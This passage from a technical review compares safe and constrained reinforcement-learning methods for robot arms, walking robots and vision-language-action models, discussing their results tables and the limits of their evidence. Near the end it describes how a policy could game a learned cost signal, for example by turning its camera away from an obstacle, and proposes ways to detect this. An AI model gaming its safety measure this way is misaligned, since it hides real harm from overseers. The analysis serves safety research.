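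The researchers trained each method three times in 18 environments. Two methods ignored the cost: PPO and its older relative, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). The others were Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO. The table gives average results relative to PPO, with cost counted only above the limit:

| Method | Task reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
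| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limits but lost most of the task reward. CPO kept most of the reward but exceeded the limits in almost every environment, probably because its cost estimates were too inaccurate. This contradicted the 2017 results, which Achiam had also worked on. On Doggo, the Lagrangian methods earned at most 5% of PPO's reward, although both ordinary algorithms had learned to make it walk.

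Reward falls partly because the shortest route in these environments often leads through danger, so staying safe often means taking a longer one. The experiment didn't include a fixed penalty, so it doesn't show whether a changing multiplier works better than a well-chosen fixed one.

Jain and colleagues trained a simulated hand with 24 joints to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. The hand had to approach the ball inside an invisible cylinder, and each step outside it added 0.01 to the cost. They compared CPO with plain TRPO and with TRPO trained on the reward minus the cost. All the policies started from 25 human demonstrations.

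After training, every policy succeeded at least 95% of the time. CPO's policies left the cylinder less often at all three cylinder widths, both during training and in 500 test attempts, but took longer to learn the task. The fixed penalty had only one per-step size, so a heavier penalty might have kept policies inside the cylinder as often as CPO did.

The researchers also tested CPO with cost limits of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. For most of training, the average cost stayed at the limit, as expected from the cup-placing example. Setting the boundary also took some trial and error. The robot could not learn to grasp when its hand had to stay strictly between its starting point and the ball, so the researchers extended the cylinder by a tenth at each end.

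### Eleven limits on a walking robot

Walking robots are a good test of whether limits save the designer work, because their rewards often contain many penalties. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) lists five earlier controllers whose rewards had between 6 and 14 terms. Its reward has three terms, for following commands, saving torque and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints cover the rest, including joint angles, joint speeds, body contact, gait and foot height.

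In simulation, the researchers trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing between 11 and 135 kilograms. The policies met all eleven limits on every robot. The researchers changed only one of the three reward weights between robots. They also adjusted several limits to each robot's size and shape, but these limits are physical quantities that an engineer can often read from the robot's specifications.

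They then doubled the weight on torque and, separately, the weight on smoothness. Each change improved the corresponding behaviour, and every cost stayed within its limit. In a single weighted sum, doubling one weight would have halved the relative weight of every other term, including the penalty for harm.

The researchers tested the policies on two real robots, outdoors and indoors, and checked three of the limits using about 25 minutes of sensor data from one robot. The limits allowed joint angle, speed and torque to each be outside the desired range in at most 2.5% of cases. The measured rates were 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2%, respectively.

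These robots did not use up their allowances, unlike Jain and colleagues' hand. One reason is that Kim and colleagues used a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that is almost flat when the cost is low and becomes very steep near the limit. They compared it with P3O, a method that penalises a cost only while it is over the limit:

| Constraint | Limit | Cost with P3O | Cost with the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
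| Joint angles outside their range | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Departure from the gait pattern | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Foot speed on contact (m/s) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Left-right asymmetry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Joint torques outside their range | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

With P3O, four of these costs ended at or close to the limit. The torque cost stayed near zero under both methods, presumably because the robot had nothing to gain from exceeding its torque range. So a robot uses up its allowance for a cost only when incurring that cost helps with the task, and even then an algorithm can keep the cost below the limit. But the barrier has its own settings, and with two of the alternatives the researchers tried, the robot exceeded a velocity limit by more than a quarter.

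Several limits can also interfere with each other. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes redundant constraints, which push the policy in nearly the same direction, from conflicting ones, which push it in opposite directions. A limit on speed and a limit on collisions are often redundant, and an algorithm that adds both penalties overcorrects. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, an ordinary Lagrangian method kept its worst cost at 61% of the limit and earned a reward of 137. The paper's method skips constraints that duplicate or oppose one it has already selected, then updates the policy using one of the rest. In the same task, it earned 221 with its worst cost at 104% of the limit. The paper also notes that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to η and to the starting value of λ, so each added limit can require more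 tuning.

### A well-tuned penalty can also keep a limit

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, compared constraints with carefully tuned penalties. They trained a simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot to walk forward without tilting more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in any direction. For each method, they searched a grid of settings and picked one that gave high speed and few violations.

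A robot rewarded only for speed had an estimated 0.85 probability of tilting too far. With a tuned fixed penalty, it violated the tilt limit three times in 25,000 training steps. A Lagrangian method did much worse than the fixed penalty, with an estimated violation probability of 0.02 and tilts of about 20 degrees. One likely reason is that the multiplier starts near zero and needs many updates to reach a value that protects the robot.

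Two methods without this delay did as well as the fixed penalty. CRPO, which stops pursuing the task reward whenever a cost is too high, had no violations in 25,000 steps. The researchers' own method, ROGER, had one in 50,000. It recalculates the weights at every step from how close the robot is to its limits. If x₁ and x₂ are the estimated sideways and forward tilts as fractions of the limit, the weight on speed is

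$$1-\min\bigl(x_1^2+x_2^2,\ 1\bigr)$$

and the penalties share the remainder. At half the sideways limit and no forward tilt, speed has 75% of the weight. At the limit it has none.

The robot trained with ROGER reached 0.6 metres a second, as fast as the one trained only for speed. The robots trained with the fixed penalty and with CRPO reached about 0.3. (The paper describes the difference as 50%, but these figures make it about 100%.) Constraints therefore weren't necessary to keep the robot upright, but continually adjusting the weights let it walk faster at the same level of safety.

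The researchers then trained a real 60-kilogram robot from scratch with ROGER. It learned to walk at about 0.3 metres a second in under an hour, and in five trials it never fell or tilted more than 10 degrees. This is stronger evidence than most in this field, because the robot had to stay safe while it was still learning. But they did not train the real robot with a fixed penalty or any other method, so the only comparison is in simulation.

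ROGER also works best when good performance doesn't require going near a limit, as with walking upright. On a simulated one-legged hopper, which is harder to balance, it reduced average tilt by 59% compared with the standard reward but could not rule out falls. Other methods also vary in performance. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite an earlier study of a four-legged robot in which CRPO led to around 960 violations per 1,000 episodes.

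### A force budget that nearly every attempt broke

In *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg, mesh a gear and thread a nut, with the aim of never pressing harder than 5 or 10 newtons.

The ordinary version used PPO and a reward with a fixed penalty for excessive force. The constrained versions kept this reward and added a limit on excess force. The cost of each step was the force above the cap, in newtons, multiplied by the step's duration. The limit on the total cost of an attempt was 18% of the PPO policy's average. The constrained versions used CPO, a Lagrangian method or FOCOPS, another algorithm for CMDPs. FOCOPS did best in every case.

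They also tested a limit that applies at every step. The arm's controller behaves like a spring, so the force it exerts depends on how far the commanded position is from the actual one. A program calculates which commands would keep the force under the cap and, if necessary, replaces the policy's command with the nearest of these. It also slows the arm as it approaches contact. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of attempts that succeeded, and the second is the percentage that succeeded without ever exceeding the cap:

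| Task and cap | PPO with a fixed penalty | FOCOPS with a budget | PPO with a limit at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, 10 N | 97.7 / 49.5 | 77.8 / 77.2 | 90.5 / 90.5 |
| Gear, 10 N | 99.8 / 11.6 | 58.3 / 50.8 | 98.4 / 98.4 |
| Nut, 10 N | 97.5 / 18.6 | 90.6 / 68.6 | 87.2 / 87.2 |
| Peg, 5 N | 97.7 / 0.3 | 35.9 / 25.2 | 78.0 / 78.0 |
| Gear, 5 N | 99.8 / 0.0 | 67.2 / 8.0 | 94.7 / 94.7 |
| Nut, 5 N | 97.5 / 0.0 | 89.5 / 0.3 | 61.4 / 61.4 |

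At 10 newtons the budget helped a lot, though it lowered overall success. At 5 newtons it hardly helped with the gear and the nut, even though FOCOPS met the budget. In nut threading, the arm used only 2.24 of the 6.64 newton-seconds allowed per attempt, but it exceeded 5 newtons in 638 of 640 attempts. The budget was the wrong kind of limit for a part that breaks at 5 newtons, because an arm can press too hard for a moment in every attempt and still have a low total.

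The other constrained methods did worse. Under the 5-newton cap, the Lagrangian method succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on any task. The three methods used different neural networks, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the fixed penalty, because it began at a random threshold between 5 and 10 newtons and the researchers did not tune it for either cap.

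Constrained methods also did poorly in *ContactRL* (2025), a study of robots that touch a person's hand while they work together. In 1,000 simulated episodes, a method designed for this task succeeded 87.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a Lagrangian method and 33.3% for CPO. The task-specific and Lagrangian methods both had a safety violation rate of 0.20%, compared with 2.41% for CPO.

### Limits in every reachable state

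Averaging can hide danger in rare situations. Suppose a person stands near the rack 2% of the time, and the arm makes 0.29 hard contacts a minute when nobody is there. It can then make up to 0.79 hard contacts a minute next to the person and still average no more than 0.3.

Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, respond by applying the limit everywhere. Let Q_c(s, a) be the expected future cost after taking action a in state s. Instead of limiting its average, they require

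$$Q_c(s,a)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state and action that the policy can reach}$$

Suppose the cup-placing arm's limit applies to the expected contacts for the rest of a shift, and the arm keeps to one behaviour per shift. Mixing Fast and Slow shifts is no longer allowed, because every Fast shift would have an expected rate of 0.5 contacts a minute. Medium becomes the best behaviour, as it did with Jiang and colleagues' penalty, and no shift has an expected rate above 0.3.

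This still limits an expectation, so an unlucky shift can have more contacts. Zhou and colleagues chose it over a ban on risky states because some risks depend on what the robot does next. When two cars meet at a narrow passage, entering is riskier than waiting, but a car can enter safely if it negotiates well. A ban on entering would prevent the car from learning how to do so safely.

Such a limit needs a separate multiplier for every state and action, which is far too many to store. Zhou and colleagues approximate them by multiplying the task objective by

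$$e^{-\kappa\sum_i Q_{c_i}(s,a)}$$

where κ sets how strongly predicted risk suppresses the task. With κ = 1, the task has its full weight when the predicted risk is zero and 37% when it is 1. They combined this with Recovery RL, an existing method in which a second policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high.

They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that had to avoid moving obstacles, and on simulated driving:

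| Method | Robot: reward | Robot: collisions | Driving: reward | Driving: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned fixed penalty | 1,134 | 69.7 | 159 | 0.55 |
| Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 125 | 0.24 |
| Recovery RL with suppression (κ = 3 for the robot) | 1,215 | 4.4 | 83 | 0.08 |

On the walking robot, suppression cut collisions by a third and lowered the reward by 5%. In driving, it cut collisions by two thirds, but the reward also fell by a third, which the paper calls a small decrease. On recorded data from real driving, the method improved on Recovery RL by 2% in collision rate and 38% in harsh braking. The researchers then used it on a fleet of real vehicles and report similar results, without giving figures.

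These tests don't show whether the method keeps the robot safe in rare states, because they report average numbers of collisions, and a robot can lower its average by being more careful in common states. The derivation also weights each state by how often the robot visits it, so rare states again contribute little to training.

Bagci and colleagues' limit at every step has clearer support. In the tests in the table, the arm never exceeded the cap in 640 attempts for each combination of task and cap. But the program can only enforce the cap if it has the controller's exact stiffness and other settings at each moment. When the researchers gave it standard values instead, the share of safe successes with a related planning method fell from 97.6% to 32.4% on the peg task. Without the limit on approach speed, it fell to 59.1%. All of these tests were in simulation, where the exact values are available.

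Training with the limit also didn't make the policy itself gentle. On the 5-newton peg task, when the researchers switched the limit off after training, the policy produced about 22 times as much excess force as one trained without it. The program had softened harsh commands during training, so they had no bad consequences and training did little to discourage them.

### What compliance with a limit can show

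Most of these experiments evaluate the robot on the same cost used to train it. A low score therefore shows that the algorithm can meet a stated limit, but not that it reduces unwanted behavior the designer left out of the cost.

In one of Safety Gym's environments, a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding dangerous areas, and there is also a vase in the scene. Hitting the vase adds no cost, so a robot that knocks it over in every episode can have a perfect safety score. To find out whether constraints reduce harm that has no stated cost, researchers could train robots with and without a limit on entering the dangerous areas and count how often each hits the vase. Ray and colleagues reported only the stated costs.

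Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong came closer to such a test when they trained their one-legged hopper with a limit on only torque or only tilt. With only the torque limit, it used as little torque as a hopper with both limits, but tilted about as much as one trained with the standard reward. With only the tilt limit, it stayed as upright as a hopper with both limits, but used about as much torque as one trained with the standard reward. These results come from one simulated robot, and in other tasks two harms may be so closely linked that limiting one reduces both.

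The cost can also be measured wrongly. Suppose the sensor on the cup-placing arm misses half of all hard contacts. Fast then appears to make 0.25 hard contacts a minute, which is under the limit, so λ falls to zero and the arm works Fast all the time. The recorded rate would stay within the limit while the true rate was 0.5. Bagci and colleagues found a similar problem in nut threading because they scored the arm on something other than the budget it had trained on. If they had reported only the budget, FOCOPS would have looked completely successful.

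Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty of specification. Ray and colleagues discuss the same objection and reply that designers can learn costs from human feedback, as they can rewards, and that a cost may be easier to reuse. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. If so, designers could refine a few costs over many tasks and gradually find their gaps. Ray and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and their experiments did not test it.

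## Constraints in vision-language-action models

Ray and colleagues' idea of reusing one cost function across many tasks suits vision-language-action models (VLAs), because a single VLA carries out many instructions. Developers usually train a VLA by imitation first, teaching it to predict the next action from recordings of competent behaviour. Some then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, typically with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Neither stage measures harm, so the model learns to avoid harm only where the demonstrators avoided it or where it makes the task fail.

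### More success without more safety

Success did not reliably indicate safety in SafeVLA-Bench, where Fan and colleagues had five policies attempt the same kitchen tasks from the same starting states. Success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe episodes stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. A little under half of each policy's successes were unsafe, so the most successful policy had the most unsafe successes, 37.7% of all its episodes, compared with 20.0% for the least successful.

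Fan and colleagues then used their safety checks for training. They recorded 1,600 attempts by the VLA π0.5 on one set of tabletop tasks and formed 607 pairs that began in the same state. Both attempts in a pair succeeded, but only one was safe, and the researchers trained the model to prefer that one. Over three training runs, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. A reward for success alone gives both attempts in a pair the same score, so it could not have taught the model this preference.

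### Five costs in simulated houses

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a VLA under an explicit limit on harm. The starting model was SPOC, which was trained by imitation to control a mobile robot with an arm in simulated houses. The robot's tasks were to find an object, pick up an object in view, and find and fetch an object.

A robot can't learn to avoid hazards that it never meets, so the researchers trained it in a large variety of computer-generated houses containing situations that tend to provoke unsafe behaviour. A program recognises five kinds of violation:

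- Corner: the robot collides in a spot where it can reach little of the surrounding floor.
- Blind spot: it collides with an object that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- Fragile collection: it disturbs objects in a dense cluster.
- Critical point: it disturbs an object that was barely stable. To find such objects, the program gives every object a tiny push and notes which ones move.
- Dangerous equipment: it touches something on a list of hazards, such as a gas canister or a handsaw.

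Each violation counts the same, however severe it is. If one develops over several steps, the last step receives the cost.

The training problem is a constrained Markov decision process with a limit b on the average cost and a Lagrange multiplier λ, as in the cup-placing example. The program also rescales the two parts of the objective, weighting the task by 1/(1 + λ) and the cost by λ/(1 + λ).

The researchers set the limit b at 20% of the average number of violations per episode by FLaRe, a version of the same model fine-tuned for success alone. For finding objects, FLaRe averaged 11.6 violations, so the limit is 0.2 × 11.6 = 2.32. Because this limit depends on how unsafe FLaRe was, it isn't a measure of acceptable harm.

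These are the results for finding objects, together with two harder tests. In one, the researchers reworded the instructions with synonyms. In the other, they gave the robot tasks that it could almost never complete:

| Test | Measure | SPOC (imitation only) | FLaRe (success only) | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Success | 43.0% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Ordinary | Cost | 13.5 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
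| Synonyms | Success | 34.0% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Synonyms | Cost | 11.4 | 41.5 | 2.5 |
| Nearly impossible tasks | Cost | 14.6 | 71.7 | 2.2 |

Over all three tasks, SafeVLA's cost averaged 84% less than FLaRe's, and its success rate was about 4% higher.

Fine-tuning for success alone nearly doubled the success rate in the ordinary test and left the amount of harm about the same. But when the robot could not succeed, it caused about five times as much harm as before fine-tuning, often by colliding repeatedly. A reward for success gives a failing robot no incentive to stop. The robot trained with SafeVLA instead explored cautiously for a while and then often stopped moving.

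Avoiding harm may also have helped the robot succeed. FLaRe failed more often in episodes with more unsafe behavior, and a robot stuck in a corner does not reach its target. Safety and success conflict less here than they do for the cup-placing arm.

Although the formal problem gives each kind of harm its own limit, the training program adds the five costs together and limits only the total. Corner and blind-spot collisions made up 96% of FLaRe's total, and both fell sharply. Contacts with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per episode, even though the paper describes reductions in every category. If the figures come from the usual 200 test episodes, that is an increase from about 4 contacts to 13, which may be chance. But the limit allows such an increase, because touching a gas canister adds no more to the total than bumping into a wall. The robot can make up for one by avoiding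 the other, as it can when its reward is a weighted sum.

### What the limit added to a penalty

FLaRe doesn't use the costs at all, so comparing it with SafeVLA doesn't show whether keeping the costs out of the reward helps. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained FLaRe-RS, which subtracts the same costs from the reward.

Another experiment in the paper puts an upper bound on FLaRe-RS's cost. Training SafeVLA in simple one-room scenes without the hazards gave a cost of 5.01 for finding objects, which the paper describes as worse than FLaRe-RS. The penalty in FLaRe-RS must therefore have reduced the cost from 12.4 to less than 5.01, at least 70% of the reduction that SafeVLA achieved with its separate limit. This also means that training in the hazardous scenes affected the cost more than the choice between a penalty and a limit. Without those scenes, SafeVLA's success rate also fell,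 from 86.5% to 64.5%.

Another experiment replaced the changing multiplier with several fixed weights. Those that kept the cost within the limit all led to lower success rates than the multiplier. In principle, a weight fixed at the multiplier's final value defines the same objective. The multiplier's advantage may therefore come from how the weight changes during training, or from not having to find a good value by trial and error.

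### Predicting collisions in generated video

A real robot must collide with things before it can learn from collisions. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves this learning into a world model that predicts what the robot's camera would see after each action. For each set of four tasks, *SafeDojo* trains the world model and its evaluators on 1,500 simulated attempts, half of which include a collision.

To improve the policy, the program samples 16 attempts from the same starting point and generates a video of each. One network scores every predicted frame for success. Another, the safety head, uses the world model's internal state and the planned actions to estimate the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The risk score of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, and the limit is 0.2.

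The policy learns through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the 16 attempts with one another. The program works out how far each attempt's reward and cost lie from the group average, in standard deviations, and combines them as

$$A = A_r - \eta\,A_c$$

where η is a Lagrange multiplier. Attempts with a high A become more probable.

The researchers compared several methods on 16 simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target object. All of them started from the same model, which had learned by imitation from collision-free demonstrations:

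| Training after imitation | Episodes without collision | Success | Safe success | Share of successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
| PPO, success only | 61.4% | 54.1% | 39.9% | 26% |
| World model, success only (WMPO) | 64.4% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 26% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% |

The two constrained methods, SafeDojo and SafeVLA, made successes safer by the same amount. SafeDojo's higher rate of safe success comes from completing more tasks. With the obstacles moved to new positions along the robot's path, the two methods tied at about 49.5% safe success.

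The difference between constrained and unconstrained training was larger on real robot arms, which attempted five tasks ten times each. With SafeDojo, the arms succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts and avoided the obstacle in 35 of those 38. With SafeVLA, they succeeded in 20, 18 of them safely. With WoVR, another world-model method that rewards only success, they succeeded in 33 but hit the obstacle in 22 of those.

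An experiment on a single simulated task separated the effect of measuring harm from the effect of adjusting its weight. The robot succeeded safely in 38% of episodes without the safety head, 46% with the safety head and a fixed weight, and 48% with the safety head and an adjustable weight. As with SafeVLA, most of the improvement came from measuring harm at all. The difference between 46% and 48% is too small to show, on one task, that adjusting the weight helped.

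The starting value of the weight η mattered much more. With starting values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, safe success was 38%, 58% and 26%, respectively. Training consisted of only 20 to 100 updates, which left little opportunity to correct a bad starting value. In the selected version, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, so each update would have lowered η by only 0.005. At that point the limit no longer constrained the policy, and the designer had in effect set the penalty weight by choosing its starting value.

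SafeDojo's cost calculation also allows short collisions. An attempt in which contact is certain for three steps and there is no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the limit. Fan and colleagues found that excessive force is usually this brief. In the tabletop episodes that broke a force limit, the longest stretch above it typically lasted one step.

### Learning where the robot can still recover

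*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) argues that Lagrangian training is a poor way to make a robot safe. The multiplier can oscillate, the results are sensitive to its settings, and a limit on average cost still permits an occasional serious violation. The paper also argues that a penalty applied in every state makes the robot too cautious where there is no danger.

Zhang and colleagues' results support some of this. When they tried two other rules for updating the multiplier, the cost of picking up objects rose from 0.37 to 1.65 with one and to 2.27 with the other. One of these rules also led to a cost of 3.33 for finding objects, above the original limit of 2.32. SafeDojo's dependence on its starting weight is further evidence of sensitivity. The evidence for oscillation is weaker, because in SafeVLA's training the cost usually fell below the limit within about 1 million of the 15 million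 steps and remained stable.

Tayal and Nambi's alternative uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can still stay safe. It starts from a safety margin ℓ(s), which is positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. For example, ℓ could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance.

A positive margin now doesn't mean that the robot can stay safe. Suppose an arm moves towards a rack at 1 metre a second and can slow down by at most 5 metres a second every second. It needs 10 centimetres to stop. At 5 centimetres from the rack it has not touched anything, but no action can prevent the collision. The reachability value captures this:

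$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \gamma^t\,\ell(s_t)$$

The inner part finds the worst moment of an attempt, and the outer part chooses the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If V is zero or more, some policy can keep the robot safe; if it is negative, every policy eventually leads to a violation. Many safe attempts can offset a collision in a constrained Markov decision process, but not here, because V depends only on the worst moment.

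A neural network called the safety critic learns a version of this value for each action, using the rule

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\,\min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

so an action has a low value if either the present state or the best available future is unsafe.

The critic then determines which objective the program uses to update the policy. Where the critic's value for the policy's intended action is above a small threshold, the program uses only the task reward. Elsewhere, it ignores the reward and adjusts the action to raise the critic's value. The program still has a multiplier that rises while the average cost exceeds a budget, but it affects only the updates in states that the critic classifies as unsafe.

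The researchers tested ShieldVLA in five simulated environments. In this table, the first number in each cell is the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without any violation, and the second is the average cost:

| Environment | Success only | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding obstacles | 8% / 45.7 | 22% / 2.7 | 32% / 1.3 |
| Wheeled robot indoors | 30% / 22.2 | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.9 |
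| House: finding objects | 45% / 13.2 | 59% / 1.8 | 68% / 1.4 |
| House: fetching objects | 15% / 14.1 | 34% / 9.0 | 49% / 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 10% / 45.0 | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.5 |

Safe success was 13 percentage points higher on average than with SafeVLA. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but averaging the reductions for their individual environments gives 47%, and comparing total costs gives 55%.

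ShieldVLA was also less sensitive than SafeVLA to changes in appearance. Changing the colours in the wheeled robot's surroundings raised SafeVLA's cost from 14.6 to 22.6 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 7.8.

One experiment tested the gate itself by replacing it with a penalty, calculated in every state from the same safety critic and given an adjustable weight. On the wheeled robot, safe success fell from 54% to 33%, while the cost rose only from 6.9 to 7.8. So the gate mainly helped the robot complete its task, and most of the reduction in cost relative to SafeVLA came from elsewhere, probably from the critic and its training signal. Because both versions had the same information about harm, this is good evidence for a gate over a penalty, but it comes from one environment.

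The mathematical guarantee about V applies only when V is exact. A neural network trained on limited data and estimated margins has errors, so Tayal and Nambi describe their safety claims as empirical. The critic also learns the boundary only where the robot has been close to it, which is a problem if dangerous situations are rare.

### Correcting actions at run time

*VLSA* (2025) similarly argues that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective, so the robot's behaviour still depends on the model's probabilistic outputs. It proposes leaving the model unchanged and adding a layer that needs no training and corrects unsafe actions while the robot works.

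The layer, called AEGIS, uses a control barrier function. Let h be the distance between the arm and an obstacle. The layer allows only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive constant. With α = 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 20 centimetres a second when it is 10 centimetres away, but only 2 centimetres a second at a distance of 1 centimetre. If the VLA's action breaks this rule, the layer replaces it with a similar action that obeys it. The arm slows as it approaches and never reaches the obstacle.

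In theory this guarantee is stronger than any the training methods offer, because it holds at every moment instead of on average and no amount of task reward can override it. But it holds only if the layer has accurate positions for the arm and the obstacle, the robot moves as commanded, and a permitted action exists. It also covers only the hazards that h describes, so a layer that measures only distance to obstacles won't stop the arm from tilting a full cup.

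*SafeDojo* tested AEGIS on the model that had learned only by imitation. With obstacles near the target, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 63.9% to 81.5%, more than any of the trained methods did. But success fell from 52.1% to 32.4%, and safe success from 39.0% to 28.5%. On the four tasks in which the robot put groceries in a basket, the robot still collided in 41% of episodes, so the conditions for the guarantee often didn't hold. *SafeDojo* points to the need for precise geometric models and camera calibration. On real arms, AEGIS raised safe successes from 5 to 8 in 50 attempts, while total successes fell from 10 to 9.

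Success may also have fallen because a correction can leave the arm in a position that never appeared in the demonstrations, and the model has not learned how to continue from there. Bagci and colleagues' arm, which trained with its force limit active, lost much less success on most tasks. In addition, SafeDojo tested a competing method, which that method's developers might have set up better.

### Who supplies the cost

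All of these methods depend on a signal that measures harm. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs by hand as five rules in a simulator. The rules do not measure how hard the robot hits something or whether it spills what it carries.

The researchers tested whether the robot had learned to avoid more than the five listed harms. They asked GPT-4 to propose new categories from records of unsafe behaviour, then measured five of these, including objects falling, collisions with walls, and pointless spinning. SafeVLA's cost on the new categories was more than 90% below FLaRe's, although its training had not used them. But between 95% and 100% of the violations in each new category also broke one of the original rules. The new categories mostly describe the same events under different names, so the result provides little evidence about harms that the original rules miss.

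Hand-written checks can also flag contact that a task requires. In 26 of the 58 tasks that Fan and colleagues analysed, every policy had some unsafe successes. In one of these tasks, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every success by every policy broke a safety condition. Either the task requires the contact that the condition forbids or all the policies share an avoidable fault, and the data can't show which. If the contact is necessary, a robot trained under that condition could satisfy it only by not completing the task.

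Exempting a whole task from a check can also remove the check where it is still needed. A robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack, so Fan and colleagues switch off the tilt check for that task. The check stays off for the whole episode, including while the robot is only carrying the bottle.

SafeDojo learns its cost from simulated collisions. Given one step with contact and one without, its safety head assigned the higher probability to the step with contact 91 to 97% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. But the training labels record only whether contact occurred, so a light touch counts as much as a hard blow.

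Tayal and Nambi use a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to answer questions about each camera image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. Their method adds the answers with fixed weights and calibrates the total using one label per episode for whether anything unsafe happened. Some questions are hard to answer from the information given. In the household tasks, one question is whether the robot hit something it had seen earlier, but the model receives only the current image.

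The resulting scores were barely better than chance. Given one safe and one unsafe image, the model ranked them correctly about 55% of the time in the household task and 61% with the wheeled robot. These figures may understate its accuracy, because the household test counted every image from an unsafe episode as unsafe, including harmless ones, and the wheeled robot test used difficult images from before contact.

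A smaller version of the model did even worse with the wheeled robot, at 50% to 55%. Yet the robot trained on its scores reached its goal safely in 56% of episodes with a cost of 7.6, compared with 54% and 6.9 with the larger model. ShieldVLA's results are therefore hard to attribute to accurate scoring. The critic may extract a usable signal from many noisy scores, or other parts of the method may matter more.

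The researchers also replaced the scores with a simple signal that changes only when the robot collides. This lowered the wheeled robot's cost from 6.9 to 2.8, but safe success fell from 54% to 31%. The arm showed the same pattern. The effect was reversed in the fetching task, where safe success rose from 49% to 60% and the cost rose from 5.5 to 7.1. A collision signal is accurate but gives no warning before contact, which was also the weakness of the collision penalty in Hao's experiments.

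A policy may learn to exploit errors in a cost, just as it exploits errors in a learned reward for success. If the cost is computed from the robot's own camera, turning the camera away from an obstacle can lower the measured risk as much as moving away from it. ShieldVLA's recovery step could make this worse because it pushes the policy towards whatever actions the critic rates as safe, even when the critic is wrong. For the robot arm, Tayal and Nambi train two critics and use the more pessimistic estimate, which reduces the problem but does not remove errors that both critics share.

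None of these three training studies directly tested whether a policy had learned to exploit its cost signal. SafeVLA's main results use the same rules for training and evaluation, so they could not reveal such gaming. The other two provide indirect evidence because they train on estimated costs but use the simulator's records to check for collisions. Those collisions fell, so any gaming did not cancel the benefit. SafeDojo's robot still collided in 27% of episodes, however, and the results don't show how many of those collisions the safety head had failed to predict.

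To test whether a policy is learning to avoid detection rather than to avoid harm, researchers could record both the estimated and the actual cost throughout training, much as Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived and true success. If the estimate kept falling while the actual cost levelled off or rose, the policy would be learning to avoid detection.

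## Priorities, gates and early termination

Lagrangian training measures the cost separately but still adds cost and reward together to update the policy. A designer can instead rank the objectives, correct each objective's update before combining the updates, or cut off the reward when the robot breaks a limit.

### Safety first, task second

A lexicographic objective ranks policies by a first objective and uses a second only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that under this rule a gain in the first objective, however small, outweighs a large gain in the second, so no finite penalty weight can reproduce the whole ranking.

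If the cup-placing arm puts avoiding hard contacts first and placements second, Slow beats Fast and Medium, however many cups they place. But Hovering ties with Slow at zero hard contacts, so placements decide between them, and Hovering still wins because the sensor credits it with more. The priority stops the arm from accepting hard contacts to work faster, but it doesn't correct the sensor's faulty count.

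A strict priority can also make a robot useless. If Slow knocked the rack once in 1,000 minutes, standing still would rank above it. Designers therefore often set a threshold on the first objective and use the second to choose among the policies that meet it. If the arm must keep to one behaviour, a limit of 0.5 hard contacts a minute selects Fast, 0.3 selects Medium and 0.29 selects Slow.

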